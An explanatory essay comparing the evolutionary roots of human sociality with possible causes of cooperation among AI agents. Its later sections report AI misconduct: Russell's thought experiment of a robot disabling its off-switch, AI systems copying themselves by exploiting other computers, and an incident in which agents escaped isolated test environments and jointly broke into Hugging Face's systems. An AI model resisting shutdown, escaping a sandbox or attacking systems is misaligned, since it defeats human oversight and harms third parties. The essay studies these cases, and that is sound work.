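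Evidence from marmosets supports part of this account. Young marmosets babble most around weaning, when they rely heavily on helpers for food, and adults are more likely to approach a babbling infant. In one experiment that Hrdy and Burkart describe, researchers separated twins from their parents for 40 minutes a day during their first two months. They reliably answered one twin's calls with recorded parental calls and answered the other's less consistently. The twin that received reliable answers developed adult-sounding calls sooner. Because marmosets and humans are only distantly related, the similarity between their infants suggests that shared care itself favours vocal infants.

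But marmosets also complicate the hypothesis, because they have helpers and yet never developed anything like human language or institutions. Hrdy and Burkart suggest that shared care had different effects in humans because it acted on a much more powerful ape brain. That is plausible, but nobody can observe early human infants to check, and they call their reconstruction inevitably speculative. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* notes that biologists also disagree about whether "cooperative breeding" is the right label for humans. Whether mothers needed help matters more than the label, and the food figures suggest that they did.

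Grandmothers are obvious candidates to provide this help. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes developed a version of the grandmother hypothesis from work with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Hadza women dig up starchy tubers that small children aren't strong enough to extract. A mother's foraging usually supported her children, but when she had a newborn, her weaned children relied on their grandmother. Hawkes argues in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023) that such help let mothers have their next baby sooner. Women who aged more slowly could help for longer, so selection favoured longer lives, which allowed still more help.

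By Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors a woman giving up one more child only if her help adds more than two grandchildren, because she is half as related to a grandchild as to a child. That condition is easier to meet late in life, when another pregnancy is risky and she may not live to raise the child. In a simulation that Hawkes cites, a population with a chimpanzee-like age structure evolved until about a third of adult females were past their fertile years. Long life after menopause also evolved in the simulations of *Grandmothering and cognitive resources are required for the emergence of menopause*, but only if grandmothers could help. These models show only that humans could have evolved this way.

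How much grandmothers help their grandchildren varies a good deal. *Grandmothers and Children's Schooling in Sub-Saharan Africa* reviews research in rural Gambia where having a maternal grandmother seemed to double a child's chances of survival, while a paternal grandmother made no difference. Among the Kipsigis of Kenya, maternal grandmothers had no positive effect, and Dogon girls in Mali tended to grow faster without one, probably because the grandmothers gave them hard work.

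The Agta present a more basic problem, because their grandmothers are often unable to help. For *Demography of grandmothering* (Page, Dyble and colleagues, 2025), researchers watched 78 young children and recorded every 20 seconds who was looking after them. Maternal grandmothers provided only 3% of infants' care, and paternal grandmothers 0.3%. Many grandmothers were dead or lived in another camp. Others were still busy with their own children, since Agta women have their last baby at about 41 on average and that child needs care until the mother is about 52. Frailty and death become much more likely from about 59. That leaves about seven years to help, and a grandmother may have to divide her help among half a dozen young grandchildren.

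The Agta figures weaken the claim that grandmothers everywhere were the main helpers, but they don't refute Hawkes. Page and colleagues counted care by people within three metres of the child, so they would have missed a grandmother digging for food elsewhere, and food is central to Hawkes's argument. The evidence on food is also disputed. Richerson and Boyd cite data showing that grandmothers among the Aché, and among the Hiwi of Venezuela and Colombia, produced much less surplus food than adult men. Hawkes answers the case for hunting fathers by arguing that Hadza men rarely catch large game and that plants provide most of the diet. The main provider may have differed from place to place, but in each case raising children at the human pace took more food than a mother could reliably supply.

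### Tasks that need a partner

Adults also need one another for their own survival. In the psychologist Michael Tomasello's interdependence hypothesis, early humans first came to depend on working together to get food. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, date the start of this change to about 2 million years ago and its consolidation to about 400,000 years ago. People who need partners have a reason to keep them alive and to act in ways that make those partners choose them again.

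Suppose two hunters can catch a deer worth ten meals to each, but neither can catch one alone. If one falls ill, the other benefits from giving him a meal if that raises the chance of their next hunt by more than ten percentage points. The sick hunter doesn't have to be a relative or return the favour, because his partner gets the meal back through the hunt. The same dependence gives people a reason to divide the meat fairly, since a greedy hunter may find nobody willing to go with him next time.

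In Tomasello's second step, which began about 150,000 years ago, modern humans extended this mutual dependence from pairs to whole groups. Members of a cultural group depended on people they hardly knew, especially when they competed with other groups. Conventions, norms and institutions helped them coordinate. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* cites cross-cultural work that gives some support for a link between needing others and helping them. In that work, people from societies with more need for coordinated work were more generous in economic games.

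Tomasello calls the psychology behind human collaboration shared intentionality. It is the ability and the wish to share goals and attention with someone else, so that each knows the other is taking part. Two people who happen to be watching the same bird begin to share attention when one catches the other's eye and both know they are watching it together.

Tomasello and a colleague used videos to test whether sharing an experience draws partners closer. Chimpanzees and bonobos stayed closer to a partner after the two had watched the same video than after they had watched different ones, so the shared experience affected them. The researchers then had a human give the viewer a knowing look just as the video began. Children came closer to the person who had looked at them, but chimpanzees did not. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, takes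 this as a sign that the children, unlike the apes, noticed that the attention was mutual.

Live Science's *Children Like Teamwork More Than Chimps Do* describes an experiment in which Yvonne Rekers and her colleagues tested whether 24 three-year-olds and 15 chimpanzees liked working together. Each could bring a board of food within reach alone, by pulling both ends of one rope, or with a partner next door, by each pulling one end of another rope. Both options gave the same reward, which was gummy frogs for the children and bananas for the chimpanzees. Children chose to work with the partner 78% of the time. Chimpanzees did so 58% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance.

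The partner got a snack either way, so the children might have chosen to work together to make sure the partner earned it. Rekers tested 12 more children with a partner who got no visible snack, and these children chose to work together 81% of the time. The chimpanzees got their food four to five seconds sooner with a partner but showed no preference for working together over working alone.

In a similar experiment, chimpanzees cooperated when it earned them more food but showed no liking for joint work itself. In *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, prefer individual over collaborative strategies towards goals*, Bullinger, Melis and Tomasello (2011) tested 12 chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary, each paired with a partner it got on with. When either choice earned two pieces of banana, the chimpanzees worked alone in 72% of trials. When joint work earned three pieces and solo work two, they worked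 together in 92% of trials.

These experiments are persuasive about the chimpanzees and children who took part, but less so about the two species. The children in Rekers's study were German kindergarteners, and many sanctuary chimpanzees are orphans. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, object that the theory relies too much on Western children and on narrow definitions that suit them. They cite a comparison of infants in three human and three chimpanzee settings that found no feature of joint attention unique to humans. It used a looser definition than Tomasello's, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as joint attention. They also cite tests in which apes followed a pointing finger to hidden food, although Tomasello thinks apes generally fail to understand pointing. He had argued a year earlier that in nearly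 all the successful tests the finger was within about 10 centimetres of the target, where an ape could mistake pointing for reaching. It seems safer to conclude that apes and humans differ in degree than that they differ absolutely.

The interdependence hypothesis also has trouble explaining why children begin pointing things out merely to share their interest at around their first birthday, many years before they could help on a hunt. Tomasello had suggested that they need time to practise, but he and Gonzalez-Cabrera now consider that answer inadequate. They combine his account with Hrdy's, proposing that babies evolved these skills to win over carers, that the skills proved useful to adults who foraged together, and that the needs of adults then favoured children who developed them further. The combination covers a weakness in each hypothesis, though Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera acknowledge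 that it is hard to test.

People came to depend on one another's knowledge as well as their labour. They relied on cumulative culture, which is knowledge that builds up over generations until no single person could have invented it. Bitter manioc, for example, is a root crop that contains cyanide, and people soak it for a long time and toast it to make it edible. Small amounts of cyanide have no taste but cause serious harm over many years. A clever cook who tested each step for herself might therefore drop one that seemed pointless and slowly poison her family. She does better to copy others, even if none of them can explain why the method works.

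Richerson, Boyd and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argue that knowledge like this lets humans survive in so many habitats. Such knowledge also depends on having many people to learn from, since someone who can compare many ways of making an arrow is more likely to find a good one. Hadza and Aché men see some 300 other men making tools during their lives, whereas a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males.

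Hawkes objects that culture can't explain how human culture began, because our ancestors needed some reason to pay so much attention to one another before they had much culture to learn. She also cites studies of hunter-gatherers in which size and strength explained the gap between children's and adults' foraging better than years of practice did. The late peak in Aché hunting suggests the opposite, but digging and hunting may well differ in how much skill they demand. Her point about origins is harder to answer. Cumulative culture can explain why people became more dependent on society once that culture had begun, but shared child-rearing is a better candidate for what started it.

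### The need to belong

Most people enjoy company, although this is not part of any of these explanations. Natural selection often works through appetites. Hunger, for example, gets people to eat even if they don't know what their cells need. Similarly, an ancestor who felt miserable alone would have stayed near helpers and hunting partners without calculating their value.

The psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued in 1995 that people have a fundamental need to belong. They thought satisfying it takes frequent, mostly pleasant contact with at least a few people, in lasting relationships where people care about each other. Frequently meeting friendly strangers isn't enough, nor is having a devoted friend one never sees. They expected the need to work somewhat like hunger, so that people with enough close friends would be less eager to make more, and a new relationship could partly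 replace a lost one.

People form bonds easily and resist ending them, even when little practical benefit remains. They also tend to be less healthy and less happy without close relationships, although illness and unhappiness can also make people lose friends. The three-year-olds who chose the shared rope provide weak experimental evidence of such a drive, since working together got them no extra food. But Rekers did not know whether the preference was innate or whether the children simply enjoyed doing things together.

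### Which causes depend on biology

One way to separate these causes is to imagine an island of adults who never age or have children, but are otherwise like everyone else. They would have no babies to feed and no need for grandmothers to help raise them. Relatedness would no longer affect selection, because nobody would reproduce. These causes, like the pressure on infants to charm their carers, depend on biology.

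The islanders would still have plenty of reasons to deal with one another. Each would have one brain and be in one place at a time, and none could copy what another had learned. They would gain from specialising, and would need two people to carry a heavy boat. Because they would keep meeting, they could also return favours. Griffiths attributes such limits largely to human biology, but any mind with limited experience and computation, and no way to copy its knowledge, would face the same problems, whatever the source of its limits.

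Death belongs partly in both groups. Ageing is biological, but losing knowledge when it ends would be a problem for any mind that could not copy that knowledge out first. Cumulative culture also belongs partly in both, because other people's discoveries would be useful to any mind, while children's eagerness to imitate probably evolved.

The need to belong has a firmer basis in biology than it first appears. The islanders would feel it from the start because they would have inherited it from ancestors who raised children and hunted together. Without such ancestors, they would still need another person's help with the boat, but their limits alone would give no reason to expect them to be lonely.

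## Whether those causes apply to AI agents

Like those islanders, AI agents do not age or raise children. But an operator can often copy what an agent has learned, while the islanders could not copy one another's knowledge. Several of the human causes also combine separate pressures, so one part of a cause may apply to AI agents when another does not.

### Lifespan

Death limits how much one person can learn and destroys any knowledge they have not passed on. Whether AI agents face the same problems depends on what counts as their death. A model's weights saved today will work the same way in fifty years if someone keeps the file and a computer that can run it. But an instance's context can be lost as soon as its run ends.

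Much less is lost when an agent's run ends than when a person dies. An instance is rather like a substitute doctor who arrives each morning fully trained but with no memory of the patients. Tomorrow's substitute will know as much medicine as today's, but won't know that the man in bed four reacts badly to penicillin unless someone wrote it on his chart. When a doctor dies, their medical knowledge is lost too, and training a replacement takes years.

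Companies also retire whole models, but because of cost, not age. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still talk to it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Retirement therefore differs from a person's death, because a company that has kept a model's weights can run the model again.

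The limit on learning time also works differently for AI agents. An instance starts with what its model learned in training and can take in far less during its own run. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Griffiths calculates that speaking that much text aloud would take over 5,000 years. The model page *GLM-5.3* describes tests in which that current model had a context of one million tokens, which is about 750,000 English words, or 83 hours of continuous speech.

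Some runs go badly long before the context is full. Models tend to use the earlier parts of a long context unevenly. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) describes Engram, a system that addresses this by ending a run when the agent stops making progress. The agent stores its code, logs and results in an archive and adds its main findings to a digest. A new agent then starts with an empty context, the task description and access to the archive and digest.

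### Notes in place of memory

Engram's digest does for instances roughly what writing does for people, and developers have built many systems of this kind. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classifies them by the memory's form, its purpose and how it changes. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) uses the same scheme and lists four forms: text in the context, changes to the weights, internal numerical states, and outside stores such as files and databases. The outside stores are closest to human writing and, like writing, can keep misleading readers long after the facts have changed.

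A successor doesn't have to be the same model as its predecessor. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) describes a memory system for programmers who use several makes of coding agent. A new agent begins with short files on the state of the project, past decisions and open tasks. It can look up parts of the full log but doesn't read all of it by default.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much such records help by interrupting a coding agent at 181 points in its work on 75 software problems and having new agents take over. Some received only the code as it stood, while others also received notes or a full log of what the first agent had done. The records cut the median number of steps by 20% to 59%, depending on the successor and the kind of record. They also raised the share of problems solved by 1 to 15 percentage points, but for two of the three successor models the gains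 from notes could have been due to chance. The records helped mostly by saving agents from rediscovering things, which is also much of how a chart helps a doctor.

It is harder to hand over something nobody has fully worked out yet. Liu (2026) tested this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. Each attempt, or "life", earned a score from 0 to 5. One agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In a separate chain, eight agents played one life each and left the next player a note of at most 300 characters. The starting position changed every time, so a memorised route was useless and only the rules were worth passing on.

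All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the chain's eighth player did about as well as the single agent had after four lives, and for the other two, about as well as it had after three or fewer. The notes preserved knowledge well, but players added to it slowly. With gpt-6.1-sol, a rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. If a rule takes three lives to recognise, a player who has seen only one may not know which details to write down.

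People may manage this better. Liu cites an experiment in which people played unfamiliar video games in chains, each with two lives and each passing a message to the next player. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Those games differed from Liu's, though, and many of the rules in Liu's games took more than one life to discover. The results come from small artificial games, so the loss may be larger or smaller in ordinary work.

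Saved memory also affects whether agents can return favours. The condition for reciprocity, that the chance of meeting again (*w*) exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit (*c*/*b*), assumes that partners remember each other. Suppose instead that an agent's record of its partner survives each gap between meetings with probability *q*, and that an agent with no record starts again by helping. A cheat can then collect *b* afresh whenever the record disappears, and earns *b*(1 − *wq*)/(1 − *w*) on average. Two steady helpers each earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*), which is more only if

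*wq* > *c*/*b*.

If a favour gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the giver, cooperation is worthwhile only when *wq* exceeds one third. Two agents that are 90% likely to meet again (*w*) but keep their records only a third of the time (*q*) have a product of 0.3, so they do better by cheating. An operator could reverse that by saving their records more reliably. Saved records can give agents the same advantage that a long life gives animals, which is more chances to repay favours, provided the agents or their owners have something to gain from the favours.

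### Reproduction without families

AI agents have no dependent young, which are the main cause of human family life. Copying an agent requires no mate, pregnancy or childhood, and a new instance has all the abilities of its model as soon as it starts. It doesn't need a grandmother's help and has no reason to charm its carers.

Training gives AI agents little reason to form households with one another, even though it resembles childhood in being long, expensive and paid for by others. A developer trains a model once and can then run it as thousands of instances. If one child's schooling could educate every later child, parents would not need much help with schooling. Most of the cost of training also falls on companies rather than on the agents.

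Kinship also doesn't play its usual role among AI agents. Hamilton's rule explains help between relatives through reproduction. An ant that helps her queen, for example, causes more copies of their shared genes to exist. Two instances of one model are as alike in their weights as clones are in their genes, but when one helps the other, no more copies result unless someone responds by running the model more. The rule therefore doesn't by itself predict that they will help each other. Any selection on AI agents has to work through whoever decides what to copy, deploy or retrain.

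### Breeding and natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI agents will meet all three. Hendrycks expects agents to vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New models will resemble old ones, even though they have no parents, because developers reuse code, data and methods. Popular models will spread and displace others. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a related argument about resemblance, that the behaviour developers choose for current models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones.

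Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whatever their motives. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law and a competitor tells its agents not to get caught. The competitor's agents have more options and may therefore make more money, which would tempt other companies to copy them.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could meet Lewontin's conditions but don't accept that this would make it selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Under blind selection nobody does, and traits that help an animal survive and breed become common, whereas in domestication humans choose which animals breed, so the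 result depends on what they want. By this test AI is domesticated, since people, not GPT-4, created GPT-5. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could breed it to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition between companies amounts to blind selection. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insist on safety. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate because it has far more uses than aircraft and its makers understand it less well.

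Their description fits today's models better than Hendrycks's does, because people still decide which models to train and release. But people can make those decisions and still get models they don't want. Hendrycks points out that an AI product can spread by only appearing useful, and users may well choose a flattering model over a more accurate one.

A further objection is that intelligence is an unusual trait to breed for. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws nearly the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich, between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the three researchers' institutes, explains that animal breeding has mostly selected for traits that don't affect human control. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping,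 but breeding AI for intelligence might. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. That is only mildly reassuring, since a chess program can do nothing except choose moves, while an agent with tools may be able to copy files.

In their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, some by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They agree that this is not yet evolution. Boudry agrees with them that an AI that escaped human control and reproduced would be dangerous, because attempts to wipe it out would leave the copies hardest to remove. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, without a final victory for the AI.

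Selection also happens during training, when developers reward some behaviours and make them more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures have this effect. The model may sometimes take part in this selection knowingly. In Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might shape future models.

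AI agents would still lack an equivalent of the human family. If developers select models for pleasant conversation, they may get models that are friendly to customers, as breeders got dogs that are friendly to people, but those models need not care about one another. Selecting for teamwork might instead produce good teammates. Selection that nobody directs need not lead to friendly relations either. Boudry describes Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there, followed by others that lived off those parasites.

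### Depending on another agent

The hunters who needed each other to catch a deer did not have to be relatives. In the 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte, Jaime Sichman and their colleagues turned this kind of need into a formal theory for artificial agents. In their dependence theory, agent *i* depends on agent *j* for a goal *g* if:

1. *i* has the goal *g*;
2. *i* cannot reach *g* alone, because it lacks an action or resource that its plan requires;
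3. *j* can perform that action or provide that resource.

A shop's agent may want to find out why a customer's payment failed when the reason is in a bank's log that only the bank's agent can read. The shop's agent then depends on the bank's agent, but the bank's agent doesn't yet need the shop's. If the bank's agent is also investigating a fraud and needs the shop's order history, each depends on the other for a different goal. In the theory, this is reciprocal dependence, and it gives them a reason to exchange information. If both want to complete the same refund, and the shop has to approve it before the bank can pay it, their dependence is mutual, and they have a reason to work together.

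One agent can depend on another without either knowing it, but the dependence will affect what they do only if at least one of them notices. Dependence also comes in degrees. If three banks hold copies of the log, the shop's agent can ask any of them, so no single bank has much power over it. Dependence varies with the agent's plan, too. If the customer can send a screenshot of the error message, the shop's agent may not need a bank at all.

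The theory says nothing about affection, family or death, and this makes it easy to apply to AI. What it needs is a difference between agents, and today's agents differ in several ways even when they run on the same weights:

- They have different tools. One controls a warehouse robot and another sends a company's email.
- They have different permissions. A hospital's agent may open patient records that an insurer's agent may not.
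- They hold different data, such as their owners' sales figures.
- They work for different owners, who answer for what they do.
- They have different goals. A buyer's agent wants a low price and a seller's agent wants a high one.

An operator who runs two agents can remove some of these differences in a few minutes by giving both the same tools and files. So when agents with the same owner depend on each other, it is often because the owner chose that, perhaps for safety or to keep each agent's context short. Differences between owners are much harder to remove. Copying the hospital's agent does not give the insurer a legal right to the records, and the buyer's agent cannot sign for the seller, however intelligent it is.

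Hendrycks suggests that selfish AIs, unlike selfish humans, could eventually stop depending on others. That seems plausible where agents depend on others because they lack skills, since this dependence should shrink as they improve. But dependence that comes from permissions and ownership will last as long as people or other agents can enforce them.

### Why agents still use language

Griffiths expects AI systems to need teaching and language only if they have to be encapsulated, because machines can otherwise transfer data or states of computation directly. But today's agents mostly exchange text, so either his claim is wrong or they are encapsulated.

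Liu's games help to decide, because Liu also ran two chains that differed from the ordinary one in a single respect each. In one, every new player received the complete record of earlier lives, with all the screens and actions, instead of a note. In the other, each player still received a 300-character note, but the writer of that note could consult the complete record. Let *M* be the average score of the single agent with its whole history, *F* the score with the full record, *C* the score when only the writer saw the record, and *R* the score in the ordinary chain. The total loss then splits into three parts:

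*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*).

The first part is the cost of replacing the agent, the second is the cost of squeezing the record into one note, and the third is the cost of writing each note from the previous one. On the ten games where gpt-6.1-sol lost most, the figures were

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82.

A new agent with the full record of the original agent's experience did not do measurably worse than the original, and the same was broadly true of the other two models Liu tested this way. These ten games exaggerate the total, which was only 0.64 across all 56 games, but the first figure strongly supports Griffiths, because agents that can copy a whole record don't need a teacher.

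The record was text, so exchanging text doesn't by itself show that agents use language as people do. A transcript works as a copy of the experience, but a note is one agent's account of it, and its writer has to decide what the reader needs, which is a large part of teaching. This takes skill, because several of the notes that came with the games stated every rule correctly, and a model still failed with them until they were reworded.

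KC and Budathoki's results support the same conclusion. For all three successor models, the full log reduced the number of steps more than either kind of notes did. But it brought the median first prompt to 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with notes. A log of several months' work would not fit into any current model's context window, so agents on long projects will have to summarise the record or look up parts of it as needed.

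Text has other advantages over direct copying. A model generally can't use a different model's internal numerical states, but Gemma and Devstral benefited from notes written by Qwen, the first agent in KC and Budathoki's main experiment. People can also read text and check it. And owners often want to keep their agents' memories private. A seller's agent that copied its whole memory to the buyer's agent would reveal the lowest price it could accept.

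Griffiths's claim therefore holds, but his condition is met more often than the ease of copying suggests. Two instances with the same owner and a short record hardly need to teach each other. Two agents from competing companies have to talk for much the same reason people do, because neither can directly access what the other knows. The companies impose this barrier deliberately, whereas the one between people is natural, so better copying technology would do little to remove it.

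The table rates each counterpart by how much reason it gives AI agents to deal with one another.

| Human cause | AI counterpart | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime limits learning | Each run has a limited context, though it starts with everything in the weights | Moderate |
| Death destroys knowledge | Runs end, but operators can save the whole record | Weak if they save it, moderate if they keep only notes |
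| Long lives let people return favours | Saved records let agents recognise past partners | Depends on the records and on having something to gain |
| Children need years of care | None, since a new instance starts with its model's full abilities | None |
| Relatives share genes | Instances share weights, but helping one another does not produce more copies | Very weak while people control copying |
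| Natural selection favoured social traits | Developers and users choose which models to keep, copy and retrain | Potentially strong, in whatever direction they choose |
| One brain can do only so much | One run can do only so much, but operators can start more | Moderate |
| Minds cannot copy their contents | Long records, different models and secrecy between owners | Weak within one owner's system, strong between owners |
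| Some tasks need a partner | Agents lack tools, data or permissions that others have | Strong between owners, often optional within one owner's system |
| People need to belong | No inherited need, though models learn social behaviour from human text | Uncertain |

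## Whether agents need interests of their own to form a society

AI agents do not inherit a need for company. Some researchers expect them to lack other social drives too, such as the wish to dominate. Others doubt that agents with nothing to gain or lose can cooperate at all.

### The argument from evolution

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a well-known case in 2019 that AI will not want to dominate anyone. They were answering the fear that intelligent machines would decide to take over the world. Their argument, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, runs roughly as follows:

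1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal.
2. Animals that seek dominance do so because natural selection gave them a drive for it.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So AI systems will have no drive to dominate, however intelligent they become, unless somebody gives them one.

LeCun later tied the second premise more closely to social life. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he wrote that evolution made humans a social species with a hierarchy and gave them drives to dominate or submit. He predicted that AI assistants would simply have drives to submit.

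The first premise is hard to dispute, since the same skill at planning can serve a burglar or a locksmith. The third needs qualification because developers and users do select among models, though that selection need not favour dominance. The second premise is less secure if it means that dominance comes from living in groups. The animals described in Scientific American suggest otherwise. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, whereas males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Male orangutans also sometimes fight over females, although they live mostly alone. Zador and LeCun use these animals to argue that dominance is separate from intelligence, but the elephants are equally good evidence that it is separate from sociality. AI agents might therefore be sociable even if they never want to dominate.

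One could similarly argue that animals owe their social drives to natural selection, and that AI agents, which did not evolve, will therefore have no social drives and form no societies. One gap in this argument is that a drive can have other sources. In *Pros and cons of sociality across ecological niches*, Raviv (2026) built different degrees of sociality into model robots that foraged for food, so the robots didn't have to evolve it. Where food was plentiful, greater sociality consistently helped only if there was no aggressive competition. LeCun himself, according to Crest Africa, proposes giving AI submission to humans and empathy as fixed objectives, which would be the equivalent of instincts. An AI built this way would have a social drive from the start, though a drive to submit to people need not make it seek out other AIs.

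The other gap is that agents may associate without any social drive, as the octopuses that hunt with goatfish seem to.

### Allies and rank as means to an end

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to Zador and LeCun. Russell imagines a robot that wants only to fetch coffee. A person might switch it off first, with a small probability *e*, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 and pressing the button carries no penalty. The robot's expected payoff is 1 − *e* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button. It will therefore press the button whenever *e* is above zero, without any hatred or desire for power.

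Russell's robot illustrates instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. LeCun replied that nobody competent would build such a robot without safeguards in its objective, and Zador argued that attacking people would be risky for the robot. Both replies in effect attach a penalty, *k*, to pressing the button, so the robot presses it only if *e* is greater than *k*. Russell doubted that designers would reliably set such penalties correctly. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks, and Russell took this as proof that a company had already given a powerful system the wrong objective. The argument was now about how well people can design objectives. LeCun still thought instrumental goals were weaker than built-in drives, but Russell's robot doesn't need a drive to dominate.

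The same reasoning applies to allies. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of translating a contract correctly alone, and a 90% chance if another agent checks its work. It has a reason to find a checker if dealing with one costs less than 30% of what a correct translation is worth. An agent can also want rank for practical reasons. If several agents share a computer, the one that decides the order of jobs can run its own first.

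LeCun also noted that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to preserve itself. Similarly, an agent that needs a checker for one contract has no reason to stay in touch afterwards, so one-off tasks may produce only brief encounters, while agents that process refunds together every day have a reason to keep dealing with one another. LeCun further argued that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in drives, or orangutans would try to dominate one another. But orangutans that feed alone on scattered fruit would gain little from rank, so their lack of interest in it doesn't show how hard an animal would work for rank that was useful.

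Philosophers have also challenged one part of instrumental convergence, the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. According to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, an agent that drops a goal hasn't failed to take the means to any goal it still has. This argument doesn't undermine the reasons for seeking allies, but an agent that doesn't protect its goals might be a less dependable ally.

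In July 2026, OpenAI agents with separate tasks escaped their isolated test environments and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Some gave up their own chances of finishing to help the others, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Yann LeCun said in an interview for Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed the incident on their badly designed isolation. If he is right, agents can cooperate for the sake of their assigned tasks without any social drive.

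### Behaviour learned from text and training

But the agents may also have learned to act like a team. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that language models first learn to imitate human writing, so they reproduce patterns that come from people pursuing goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common, to train models to complete tasks and please human raters. He thinks reward-seeking leads agents to collaborate whenever their goals overlap.

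The sociologist Or Rubin offers three hypotheses for why agents might have sacrificed themselves for the group, i24NEWS reports. They may have learned to be agreeable and so gave in to pressure from other agents, they may have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training may have rewarded groups for shared success. None of these hypotheses requires an agent to have calculated that helping would serve its own task.

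Experiments could help distinguish these causes. One useful comparison is with a base model, which has been trained only to predict text.

| Cause of teamwork | If teamwork stops being useful | In the base model | If training never rewards teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps with an assigned goal | Teamwork stops | Present only if the model can plan well enough | Teamwork continues |
| The model imitates human text | Teamwork continues | Already present | Teamwork continues |
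| Training rewarded teamwork | Teamwork continues, at least for a while | Weak or absent | Teamwork weakens |

The causes can overlap, since reinforcement learning may also make a model better at planning. Still, some evidence from base models suggests that the text they were trained on is a cause. Downes and colleagues cite research on Llama-3-8B in which the base model had a stronger tendency than the version trained to follow instructions to cooperate even when the game rewarded defecting. That counts against the common view that models cooperate too much because developers train them to be helpful, although the research covered only one pair of models and one game.

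*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues showed language models a list of other participants who all gave the same wrong answer to a question. The models often switched to the majority's answer, even though they could answer correctly alone. Training to follow instructions sharply reduced this conformity in Gemma-2 and Llama-3, but had only a slight effect in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models conformed little to begin with.

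The causes of other behaviour are harder to identify. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models show regard for other models' welfare across seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most. For instance, when designing experiments on other models, it was the most likely to give them a way to leave the interaction. It showed more regard when it had to give up less to help, and it and Gemini 3.1 Pro both favoured models from their own family. Giving another model an exit doesn't obviously help to finish a task, so this behaviour looks more learned than instrumental. But Cassel and colleagues caution that they can't easily tell whether concern for the other model caused it.

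Well-known games are a poor way to separate these causes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points out that models' training data probably includes descriptions of such games, and that an agent that is bad at pursuing goals may appear to cooperate without having any strategy. Agents have become much better at pursuing goals since the 2024 research it cites, but they have also had more chances to encounter the prisoner's dilemma in training. An unfamiliar game whose payoffs the experimenter can change would be more informative.

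### The objection from missing stakes

The objection that Downes and colleagues raise applies even to agents that work together perfectly. It can be put in three steps:

1. Cooperation, defection and punishment exist only among parties that could do better for themselves by acting against the group.
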